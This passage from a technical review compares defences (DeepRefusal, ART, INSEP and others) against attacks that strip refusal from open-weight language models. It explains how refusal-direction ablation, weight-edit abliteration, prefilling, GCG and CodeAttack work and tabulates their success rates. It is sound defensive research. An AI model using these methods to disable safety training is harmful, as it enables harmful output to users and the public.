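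CodeAttack's success on Mistral is harder to explain, and Xie and colleagues don't offer an explanation. The attack hides the request in code, and Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 it suppresses the model's recognition of harmfulness as well as its refusal direction. If Mistral doesn't recognise the hidden request as harmful, training it to refuse with r ablated won't help. Circuit breakers lowered the attack's success rate to 15.4 percent, possibly because they respond to harmful text in the answer and don't depend on recognising the request.

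An attacker can also try several attacks and keep the one that works best. Against DeepRefusal, the best attack succeeds on 2.0 percent of requests for Llama 3, 36.9 for Llama 2, 73.5 for Mistral and 1.3 for Gemma. Against circuit breakers, the rates are 48.0, 66.0, 15.4 and 39.5 percent, in the same order. Testing with only a recomputed direction is risky, as circuit breakers on Llama 3 show. The recomputed direction succeeded on 1.2 percent of requests and the original one on 48.0 percent, so the training had apparently spoiled the attacker's new estimate while leaving much of the original weakness in place.

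GCG involves random choices, so Xie and colleagues ran it three times on Llama 3. The average success rate was 3.0 percent for DeepRefusal, 2.0 for LAT and 1.0 for circuit breakers, with standard deviations of 1 to 4 points, so the three methods are indistinguishable on this attack.

### What the prefixes and the ablation each contribute

Four of the Llama 3 models use the same harmful requests and harmless conversations, and differ only in whether training included harmful prefixes and whether it removed r. Together they form a controlled experiment:

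| Harmful prefixes | r removed | CodeAttack | GCG | Ablation, new r | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 58.8 | 62.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Yes | No | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| No | Yes | 5.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Prefixes protect against prefilling but do almost nothing against ablation, while removing r protects fully against ablation but not at all against prefilling. The two attacks therefore exploit separate weaknesses, at least in Llama 3, even if the refusal direction is partly tied to the opening phrase.

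Xie and colleagues present removing r at random tokens as a way to make refusal persist throughout an answer. The result in the third row contradicts this. Without prefixes, every refusal in the training data starts at the first token, so training never teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, wherever the trainer removes r. ReFAT could have the same gap, since its training also lacks harmful prefixes.

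GCG behaves differently from the other attacks. It succeeds 50 percent of the time against either measure alone, but only 2 percent of the time against the two together. A plausible reason is that GCG both suppresses the refusal feature and makes a compliant opening likely. A model trained against only one of these still fails when both happen, and DeepRefusal regularly trains on the combination. The experiment covers one model, apparently with a single training run per row, but the choice of 100 test requests can't explain a gap of 48 points.

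### Fixed and recomputed directions

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and using a different direction for each layer. The results are again for Llama 3.

| Direction | CodeAttack | GCG | Ablation, old r | Ablation, new r | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One per layer | 6.7 | 68.0 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 0.4 |
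| Recomputed | 7.5 | 14.0 | 69.3 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

Both variants are about as vulnerable to ablation as a model whose training never removed a direction. Xie and colleagues found that recomputed directions were unstable and seldom passed the addition and removal tests. A vector that fails these tests may mostly reflect topic or vocabulary. Removing it leaves the refusal signal intact, so the model gets no practice at refusing without that signal. The same could be true of the layer-wise directions if most of them would also fail the tests.

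Using a single direction also helps because it matches the attack used in testing. That attack projects one vector out of the activations throughout the network, and DeepRefusal trains on a partial version of it. If training removed a different vector in each layer, the model may never have to refuse without the vector that the attacker later removes.

The recomputed variant's failure under prefilling is odd, because the layer-wise variant resists prefilling as well as the full method does. This run may have left out the harmful prefixes. If so, the fair comparison is with the model trained on a fixed direction without prefixes, on which prefilling succeeded 83.7 percent of the time. Compared with that model, recomputing the direction would have lowered GCG's success rate from 50 to 14 percent. The conclusion about ablation would not change, because ablation had a 0.0 percent success rate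 against the fixed-direction model even without prefixes.

These results do not show that ReFAT itself fails. Yu and colleagues measured a success rate of 10.4 percent for ablation on their Llama 3 model, far below the 75.8 percent here. The variant uses ReFAT's recomputation but apparently keeps DeepRefusal's projection, random placement and removal on harmless requests. The tests also differ. Ablating the original Llama 3 succeeded on 53.3 percent of requests in one paper and 92.5 percent in the other. ReFAT also subtracts d, which moves harmful activations onto the harmless average whether or not d controls refusal, so it may depend less on finding exactly the right vector. Later comparisons differ on how well ReFAT works, for reasons beyond the choice of direction.

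### How often to remove the direction

Removing r more often makes the model more robust but also makes it refuse more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues measured both effects on Llama 3 for six values of p. The second column shows p², the share of places affected, and the last shows the percentage of 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that the model refused.

| p | Places affected | CodeAttack | GCG | Old r | New r | Over-refusal |
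|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 14.0 | 34.0 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.8 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Removing r in one place out of a hundred during training cut CodeAttack's success rate from 46.7 to 14.0 percent. However, the model's resistance to ablation with a new direction did not improve until p reached 0.5. At p = 0.3, ablating the old direction succeeded on 11.1 percent of requests and ablating a new one succeeded on 73.5 percent, the same pattern as in Llama 2. Training with little ablation seems to teach the model to carry the refusal signal along a different direction, where an attacker can find it again.

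It is less clear why heavier training on the same fixed direction protects against new ones. When r is missing more often, the model may have to spread the signal over many directions, so removing any one has little effect. The model may also become quicker to refuse, as the over-refusal figures suggest for the two highest values. Greater caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because between 0.3 and 0.5 over-refusal rises by only 5 points (10 prompts out of 200), while the success rate of a new direction falls by 70 points.

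Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers ablation's success rate from 3.3 percent to zero but increases over-refusal by another 12 points, so 0.5 is a reasonable choice for this model. The best value could differ for Llama 2, where ablation still worked, but there are no such measurements for the other models. The figures also vary between runs or tests. At p = 0.5, ablation with a new direction succeeds on 3.3 percent of requests in this table and on 0.2 percent in the main results.

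### Other ways of finding a direction

An attacker can find a refusal direction without using the difference in means. Xie and colleagues tried three other methods on Llama 3. The first trains a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations and uses the direction perpendicular to its boundary. The other two come from work on refusal cones, which are sets of several directions that each control refusal.

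| Direction | Original Llama 3 | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 66.9 | 1.3 |
| Orthogonal directions from a cone | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Independent directions from a cone | 46.8 | 0.0 |

These results make it unlikely that DeepRefusal merely disrupts one method of estimating the direction. But the tests used Llama 3, one of the two models on which DeepRefusal had already worked best, and a test on Llama 2 would have been more revealing. The tests also don't rule out the failure that Coalson and Hong found in their ten-round experiment, where a model withstood the removal of single directions but not the removal of all ten together.

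Brugere and colleagues object more generally that training of this kind leaves harmful and harmless activations separable, so an attacker can estimate another direction from different prompts, a different layer or a different token position. The Llama 2 result supports this objection, but the Llama 3 results are evidence that a new estimate does not always succeed. Brugere and colleagues did not include DeepRefusal in their comparison of defences, so the disagreement has not been tested under common conditions.

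### Requests in other languages

The ReFAT version of Llama 3 sometimes failed when GCG made it answer in another language. Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal on 440 harmful requests translated into each of five languages. Each cell shows the attack success rate (%) before and after training.

| Model | Chinese | French | Tamil | Marathi | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.1 → 0.5 | 22.3 → 0.2 | 20.2 → 0.5 | 29.3 → 0.5 | 28.2 → 0.7 |
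| Llama 2 7B | 20.7 → 5.2 | 18.0 → 4.5 | 4.1 → 0.2 | 11.8 → 0.5 | 4.3 → 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 → 4.1 | 57.3 → 4.5 | 8.9 → 3.2 | 21.4 → 5.9 | 24.5 → 5.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.1 → 2.0 | 18.9 → 0.7 | 16.6 → 1.1 | 24.5 → 3.9 | 12.0 → 0.9 |

The rates fell in all 20 cases, although none of the training data was designed for other languages. This is encouraging, but the test does not cover ReFAT's failures, which combined a change of language with an optimised attack. Xie and colleagues also don't report how refusal training without ablation does on the same requests. That training brought the success rate on direct English requests to 0.2 percent or less in all four models, so some of the improvement in other languages probably comes from the additional refusal examples.

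### The cost in answer quality and over-refusal

DeepRefusal changed MMLU scores by less than one point on all four models. On GSM8K, Llama 3 fell from 75.4 to 72.4 and Gemma rose from 27.9 to 32.5. DeepRefusal mainly damaged conversational ability, as measured by MT-Bench. The over-refusal columns give the percentage of the 200 harmless prompts refused.

| Model | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, refusal training with prefixes | MT-Bench, circuit breakers | MT-Bench, DeepRefusal | Over-refusal, refusal training with prefixes | Over-refusal, circuit breakers | Over-refusal, DeepRefusal |
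|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.89 | 6.28 | 6.79 | 5.94 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.09 | 4.63 | 5.27 | 4.71 | 43.0 | 17.0 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.55 | 5.40 | 6.30 | 5.65 | 36.0 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.40 | 4.53 | 5.25 | 4.63 | 28.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |

Llama 3 lost 0.95 points, a large drop for a method whose developers describe the degradation as minimal. About two thirds of the loss also occurs when the model is trained without ablating r. On the other three models, DeepRefusal scored slightly higher than refusal training with prefixes. Most of the loss therefore comes from something the two methods share, and the training answers are an obvious possible cause. The harmless conversations come from UltraChat, so the model learns to imitate answers that may be worse than its own. Qi and colleagues used answers written by the model they were training, and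 its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

Circuit breakers damaged conversational ability less than DeepRefusal did on every model. Xie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that circuit breakers seriously harm Llama 3, citing scores of 58.82 on MMLU and 42.84 on GSM8K. Their table lists the same two scores for circuit breakers on Mistral. Zou and colleagues had measured 65.0 and 78.5 for Llama 3, and 58.9 and 44.1 for Mistral, so the Llama 3 entries are almost certainly copies of the Mistral ones. They are therefore not evidence that DeepRefusal preserves ability better than circuit breakers do. The error also appears in the version published at a conference in November 2025.

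Over-refusal is harder to assess. The claim that DeepRefusal does not significantly increase it has no baseline, because there are no figures for the original models. DeepRefusal refused more harmless prompts than refusal training with prefixes on Llama 3, about as many on Gemma, and far fewer on Llama 2 and Mistral. Circuit breakers refused fewer than DeepRefusal on every model except Mistral, even though the judge counted gibberish as a refusal. With 200 prompts, a rate near 29 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 12.5-point gap between the two methods on Llama 3 is probably real.

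## Abliteration-resistant tuning: simulating an edit to the weights

ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove the refusal signal from a model's activations during training. Someone who has the weights can make a more lasting change by editing them. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduced abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. ART simulates such an edit during training and makes the edited model less likely to produce harmful text.

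### Why public weights change the threat

A company that hosts a model can filter requests, monitor answers and withdraw access. It loses these options once anyone can download the weights. It also can't recall the weights, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) stress in *Deep Ignorance*, quoting the International AI Safety Report. The developer has to choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then try many edits on a private copy and keep whichever works best. According to Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, thousands of models without refusal are already public.

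Earlier defences for open-weight models mostly target harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further on harmful answers. Two of them matter here because Kuo and colleagues combined ART with them:

- TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model still prefers refusals. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.
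- SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Models* by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It trains the gradients on harmful and harmless answers to point in opposite directions, so a step that improves the harmful answers makes the harmless ones worse.

Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration and prefilling, which involve no training, raised attack success rates against such models from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. TAR and SEAM make it harder to train a model to behave harmfully, but these attacks only have to stop the model from refusing to provide information it already contains.

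### The training step

ART trains on pairs of harmful and safe answers from a public dataset of human preferences. One step runs as follows:

1. At every layer, the trainer subtracts the average activation on the safe examples from the average on the harmful ones, which gives one direction per layer.
2. The trainer removes each layer's direction from that layer's output weights, one layer at a time, and measures how far the loss on the harmful answers falls.
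3. The trainer keeps the single-layer edit that lowers this loss the most.
4. The trainer computes the gradient of a loss on the edited model and applies it to the unedited weights, together with a gradient that preserves safe answers.

The edit that lowers the loss most makes the model most willing to produce harmful text, and the trainer can find it without generating or judging any answers. Kuo and colleagues choose the layer again only every ten training steps. For a model with 32 layers, each choice takes about 34 forward passes, an average of a little over three per step.

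Choosing the layer by its effect also adds a check that ReFAT lacks. This matters because Xie and colleagues found that recomputed directions often fail to control refusal. However, each training batch contains only four pairs, so both the directions and the ranking of layers could be noisy.

The edit to each output matrix W is

W' = W(I − α r rᵀ)

where r is the layer's direction, I is the identity matrix and α is the strength of the edit. With vectors written as rows, this removes r from what the layer adds to the residual stream. This edit is narrower than that of Arditi and colleagues, who changed every matrix that writes to the stream. Kuo and colleagues also tested ART against edits to one layer at a time.

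The paper leaves unclear which contrast ART uses to compute its direction, because it uses the same pair of symbols for harmful and harmless prompts when describing the attack and for harmful answers and refusals when describing the training data. If ART contrasts two answers to the same request, it has to take the activations from the answers, because the texts are identical up to the end of the request. The resulting direction would separate complying from refusing, which may differ from the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

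### The first-order shortcut

Two losses drive the training:

L_edit = −log(CE(edited model, harmful answers) + ε)

L_retain = CE(unedited model, safe answers)

CE is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token, and ε is a small constant. With θ for the original weights, θ' for the edited ones and η for the step size, the update is

θ ← θ − η(∇_θ' L_edit + 2∇_θ L_retain)

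The trainer computes the first gradient at θ' but applies it to θ. An exact calculation would also account for how θ' changes with θ. ART ignores this dependence and treats the edit as a fixed shift in the weights.

In the edited layer, the shortcut keeps part of the gradient that the exact calculation would discard. Suppose that r is the first axis, α is 1 and the gradient for one row of W' is (3, 4). The exact gradient for that row of W, with r held fixed, is (0, 4), because the edit deletes whatever the layer writes along r. ART applies (3, 4). The extra 3 has no effect on the model under that edit, but it changes the unedited model.

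The shortcut also leaves out r's dependence on the weights. An exact gradient could push the weights towards values from which the attacker would estimate a less useful direction. ART may produce such weights by accident, but its gradient doesn't include this effect.

TAR uses the same kind of approximation, which comes from a meta-learning method called first-order MAML, and benefits more from it. A single step of simulated fine-tuning gives θ' = θ − η∇L(θ), so the exact derivative of θ' with respect to θ is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so TAR replaces I − ηH with I. Abliteration uses averages and a projection instead of gradient steps, so even the exact version of ART would not need H.

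### The logarithm and the retain term

Without the logarithm, the trainer would minimise −CE and so push the loss on harmful answers up without limit. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that maximising a cross-entropy can make training diverge. The logarithm divides the gradient by the current loss:

∇L_edit = −∇CE / (CE + ε)

At a cross-entropy of 0.5, the model assigns a typical harmful token a probability of about 0.61, and the logarithm doubles the gradient. At 10, the probability is about one in 22,000, and the logarithm cuts the gradient to a tenth. Training therefore concentrates on harmful text to which the edited model still assigns a high probability. The loss still has no lower limit, but its gradient shrinks as the cross-entropy rises. The constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero. SEAM uses the same logarithm, which Wang and colleagues added to keep unlearning from destroying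 the model's other abilities.

The retain term counteracts the remaining damage by training the unedited model on safe answers. In SEAM, these are refusals of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that training on these refusals preserved general ability better than training on ordinary harmless answers. Kuo and colleagues' notation implies that ART uses refusals too, but they also write that they left out alignment data because it increased refusals of harmless requests, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess what ART's retain term contains.

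In either case, ART never trains the edited model to refuse. ReFAT gives the model a refusal to imitate while the refusal feature is missing, whereas ART only makes harmful text less likely, without specifying what should replace it. Brugere and colleagues reimplemented ART because there was no public code, and ranked it third of seven defences on average. Perhaps because ART specifies no replacement, their ART version of Llama 3.2 1B gave evasive non-answers, such as "I'm not sure what you're asking me to do", to 163 of 500 harmful requests. A search for stock refusal phrases found only eight refusals.

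When Brugere and colleagues followed up on these non-answers by confirming or repeating the request, none of the 163 conversations produced harmful text, and in 159 the model gave the same reply word for word. But the model sometimes gave non-answers to harmless requests too. The problem may partly come from the reimplementation, which trained this model at ten times the published learning rate because it used a small adapter instead of full fine-tuning. On the other seven models, at least 91 percent of ART's answers were direct.

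### Results on Gemma 3 1B

Kuo and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B with ART for 200 steps, either alone or after TAR or SEAM. They tested the resulting models on BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions, and scored the responses with HarmBench's classifier. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Training | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Abliteration and prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
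| Original | 6 | 20 | 93 | 96 |
| ART | 0 | 5 | 49 | 67 |
| SEAM | 7 | 16 | 80 | 76 |
| SEAM, then ART | 0 | 2 | 64 | 68 |
| TAR | 5 | 4 | 76 | 66 |
| TAR, then ART | 0 | 1 | 55 | 56 |

ART lowered abliteration's success rate in all three cases, though the edited models still fulfilled about half or more of the requests. ART worked best against abliteration when used alone, so TAR and SEAM did not simply add their protection to ART's.

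No run used the same 200 steps and losses without the simulated edit, so the edit's own contribution can't be isolated. SEAM is similar to such a run because it uses the same logarithmic loss on harmful answers and trains on refusals, both with the unedited model. Abliteration succeeded on 80 percent of requests to the SEAM model and 49 percent of those to the ART model, although SEAM trained for ten times as many steps. SEAM also has its self-destructive loss, so the simulated edit isn't the only difference between the methods, but the comparison suggests that the edit accounts for much of ART's resistance to abliteration.

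ART also reduced the success rate of prefilling from 20 to 5 percent. It trains against complete harmful answers, which makes each harmful token less likely even after the preceding harmful ones. DeepRefusal, by contrast, needed harmful prefixes in its training data to resist prefilling.

The tuning had mixed side effects on answers to harmless instructions from Alpaca. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and higher scores are better.

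| Training | ROUGE-L, before ART | After ART | Harmless requests refused, before ART | After ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 24.9 | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| SEAM | 27.9 | 29.1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| TAR | 27.1 | 28.9 | 13.5% | 5.0% |

An 11 percent refusal rate is a serious drawback because Alpaca consists of everyday instructions, not questions chosen to sound dangerous. Kuo and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss the evasive replies that Brugere and colleagues found. Kuo and colleagues don't explain why ART reduced refusals after TAR. The additional training on safe answers may have repaired some of the damage TAR had done, which would also fit the rise in ROUGE-L.

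### Llama 3.1 8B and harmful fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with ART for 1,000 steps and tested it against harmful fine-tuning as well as abliteration. The figures are again percentage success rates on BeaverTails.

| Training | Abliteration | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0 | 76.6 |
| SEAM | 98.0 | 73.4 |
| TAR | 83.0 | 50.4 |
| ART | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| SEAM, then ART | 78.0 | 73.6 |
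| TAR, then ART | 67.0 | 43.0 |

ART alone gave no protection against harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues found the same with Llama 3.2 1B, where the average harm score after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.762 with ART and 0.727 without a defence. Fine-tuning can change all the weights in whatever way makes harmful answers more likely, but ART trains only against removing one direction from one layer. Combining ART with TAR gives some protection against both attacks, but abliteration still succeeds on two thirds of requests.

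These results cannot be compared with those for Gemma, because Kuo and colleagues used a different judge, BeaverDam. The choice of judge matters a great deal. In their earlier tests of Llama 3.1 8B on BeaverTails, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, abliteration succeeded on 85 percent of requests to the original model and 26 percent of those to the TAR model. With BeaverDam, the rates were 99 and 83 percent. TAR looks like a much stronger defence in the first test, though some of the difference could come from the choice of test questions.

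### Counting a request as lost if any edit succeeds

Kuo and colleagues try many edits (96 for Llama 3.1 8B) and count a request as lost if any of the edited models fulfils it. This is a reasonable worst case, since an attacker can keep several edited copies and needs only one useful answer. But the resulting attack success rate is higher than it would be for any single edited model, and higher than it would be for the same defence under the tests in the ReFAT and DeepRefusal papers.

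The size of the increase depends on the defence. Against the SEAM version of Llama 3.1 8B, one edit chosen for its success on other requests reached 58 percent on BeaverTails, and all 96 together reached 73 percent. Against the TAR version, the figures were 6 and 26 percent. So one edit broke most of SEAM's protection, while TAR's losses came from many edits that each worked on a few requests. Kuo and colleagues give no such breakdown for ART, so its 49 percent on Gemma could reflect either pattern.

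Counting a request as lost if any attempt is judged harmful also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 100 as harmful, independently each time, about 62 percent of requests would count as lost after 96 attempts even if every answer were harmless. Real mistakes tend to recur on the same requests, so the effect should be smaller, but it raises the measured attack success rates of good defences more than those of bad ones. The paper also gives two different totals for TAR on HarmBench, 33 percent in one table and 77 percent in another, for what it describes as the same search.

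### Does safety require removing the knowledge?

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require defences that eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal. As evidence, they point out that none of the defences they tested reduced attack success to the level measured without an attack. Safety training teaches a model to withhold harmful knowledge it acquired in pre-training but leaves that knowledge in the weights, so an attacker who can edit the weights only has to disable refusal.

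This shows that particular defences fall short, but not that all refusal-based defences must. ART is also a weak test of refusal-based defences because its main loss targets the harmful text itself, much as unlearning methods do.

Training on refusals has sometimes done better without removing any knowledge. Yu et al. and Xie et al. each cut the success rate of refusal ablation on Llama 3 8B to about 10 percent or less. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud et al. (2025) trained Llama 2 7B and two small Qwen 2.5 models on longer refusals that give reasons. Abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent for the ordinary models.

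Muhamed and colleagues tested several defences of Llama 3 8B against stronger attacks. RepBend changes how the model represents text during training. Decoy direction optimization (DDO), their own method, rewrites a few neurons to produce a strong decoy signal on harmful requests, which misleads an attacker who estimates the refusal direction. The first three columns show attack success rates and the last shows the share of safe XSTest prompts answered, all in percent.

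| Defence | Plain ablation | Best weight edit found by a search | Repeated ablation, worst round | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – | 94.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

A search over weight edits undid nearly all of ReFAT's protection, which supports Kuo and colleagues' claim. DDO is evidence against the strong form of that claim. It leaves almost all of the weights unchanged, so it is very unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge, yet it cut the success rate of the same search from 88.7 to 18 percent. But when the attacker repeatedly estimated new directions and removed them all, the attack eventually succeeded on more than half of the requests against every defence in the table. (The 65 percent figure is for a version of DDO with more varied decoys.) Refusal can therefore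 withstand some edits while the knowledge remains, but so far it has not withstood an attacker who keeps adapting.

Removing knowledge from a finished model has similar problems. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score just after unlearning may reflect suppression instead of lasting removal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes experiments in which a small amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text restored most of the hazardous capabilities. The researchers who ran them concluded that unlearning, like safety fine-tuning, mainly hides knowledge. Erasure can also make a model's answers unstable, which is why *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) combines it with refusal.

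Keeping the knowledge out of the pre-training data has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed 8.4 percent of the pre-training documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, over ten times as much as models with the best defences added after pre-training, and their other abilities showed no decline. The result supports Kuo and colleagues' conclusion for specialised knowledge, but filtering requires a new pre-training run, so it can't repair an existing model.

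The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. And many harmful requests need no specialised knowledge. For example, a model that can write persuasive letters can also write fraudulent ones, and no filter could remove the harmful ability without removing the useful one. For such requests, the model still has to recognise the harm and refuse.

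## INSEP and the comparison of defences on eight models

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART train a model to withstand the removal of one estimated refusal direction, but an attacker can still estimate another. Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase designed INSEP to make the estimate itself ineffective. INSEP fine-tunes a model until the activations of harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while the model keeps refusing the harmful ones. The difference between the average activations of the two groups is then a vector that has little effect on refusal.

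INSEP came first on all eight models in a comparison with six earlier defences. The comparison is also a rare independent test of ReFAT and ART. On average, ReFAT did worse than no defence, which conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues.

### The separability ratio

For each prompt, the trainer takes the activation at the last token and computes its refusal feature, p = r·h. The separability of a batch of prompts is

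d = (mean p, harmful − mean p, harmless)² / (variance of p, harmful + variance of p, harmless)

Suppose three harmful prompts have refusal features of 5, 6 and 7, and three harmless ones have 1, 2 and 3. The means are 6 and 2 and each variance is 2/3, so d = 16 / (4/3) = 12. If training moves the harmful prompts to 2, 4 and 6 and the harmless ones to 1, 3 and 5, the means are 4 and 3, each variance is 8/3, and d = 1 / (16/3), or about 0.19. The ratio fell because the means moved closer together and each group spread out. Making all the activations smaller can't lower the ratio by itself, since halving them, for example, would divide both the numerator and the denominator by four.

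In one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B, training reduced the gap between the means from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation within the groups from 0.39 to 1.33. The ratio fell from about 15 to almost zero.

The trainer recomputes r for every batch, as an attacker would after each update, and treats r as fixed when computing the gradient. By default, only the layer with the highest ratio counts towards the loss, because an attacker would want to use that layer.

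### Selecting the most separable prompts

At each step, the trainer draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keeps the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart, so training concentrates on the prompts that would give an attacker the clearest signal.

The trainer first needs an axis along which to compare prompts. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and with so few prompts, some direction will separate any two groups perfectly by chance. The trainer therefore whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then chooses the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average.

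There are about 10^37 ways to choose 64 prompts from 128. Brugere and colleagues avoid trying them all by sorting each group along the axis. They argue that the best choice is always a run of 64 consecutive prompts, because a more scattered choice adds more to the variance than to the distance between the means. Each group has 65 such runs, which leaves 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs to compare.

### Preserving refusals and helpful answers

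A model could also make the two groups overlap by losing its ability to recognise harm. Three further losses guard against this:

L = 4·d/d₀ + 4·L_refuse + 2·L_comply + 2·L_prefill

Here d₀ is the separability before training, so the first term starts at about 4. L_refuse trains the model to reproduce the refusals it gave before training, and L_comply does the same for its answers to harmless requests. The trainer drops any example that the original model got wrong. L_prefill starts the answer with a compliant opening, drawn at random from a set of 86, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The test uses different openings.

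No other defence in the comparison has a separate term like L_prefill. ART comes closest, since it trains against complete harmful answers.

INSEP trains a rank-32 LoRA for 150 steps. Its 5,056 harmful prompts include paraphrases and versions that a model translated into another language and back, because the overlap has to hold for prompts outside the training set. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca.

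### How the benchmark works

The seven defences compared are INSEP, ReFAT, ART, LAT, circuit breakers, Booster and refusal aliases. Booster defends against harmful fine-tuning, and refusal aliases are a weight edit that Truong (2026) introduced in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*. Brugere and colleagues used public code for LAT, circuit breakers and Booster, and rebuilt ReFAT, ART and refusal aliases from the papers. They did not test DeepRefusal.

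The eight models have 1 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The first two remove a single direction, one by projection and one in the affine form. The third removes several directions, and the fourth searches automatically for an effective edit. The fifth attack is prefilling. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times and repeated the first three attacks with three samples of prompts, which gives 33 measurements of harm for each defence on each model.

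A classifier scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. The composite then combines harm with the quality of the answers:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Taking the minimum prevents a good score on one measure from making up for a bad score on another. For ReFAT on Qwen2.5 7B, harm averages 0.696 over the five attacks, the lowest quality measure is 0.961, and MMLU did not fall. The composite is therefore (1 − 0.696) × 0.961, or about 0.29.

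Without the quality term, models that rarely give useful answers would rank best. LAT had a harm score of only 0.003 on Llama 3.2 1B, but that model refused about 87 percent of harmless requests. Refusal aliases scored 0.007 on Gemma 2 2B, where only 17 percent of the answers addressed the question.

### Results

The first table covers Qwen2.5 7B. The five attack columns show harm, so lower is better, and "quality" is the lowest of the three quality measures.

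| Defence | Composite | Projection | Affine | Several directions | Search | Prefilling | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.936 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.942 |
| Booster | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.200 | 0.949 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.608 | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 | 0.833 |
| None | 0.471 | 0.801 | 0.576 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.949 |
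| Circuit breakers | 0.459 | 0.797 | 0.582 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 | 0.950 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.416 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.527 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.961 |

The second table averages over all eight models, except for refusal aliases, which did not work with Phi-4's architecture. The worst-case composite replaces average harm with the harm from whichever attack works best on each model.

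| Defence | Composite | Worst-case composite | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

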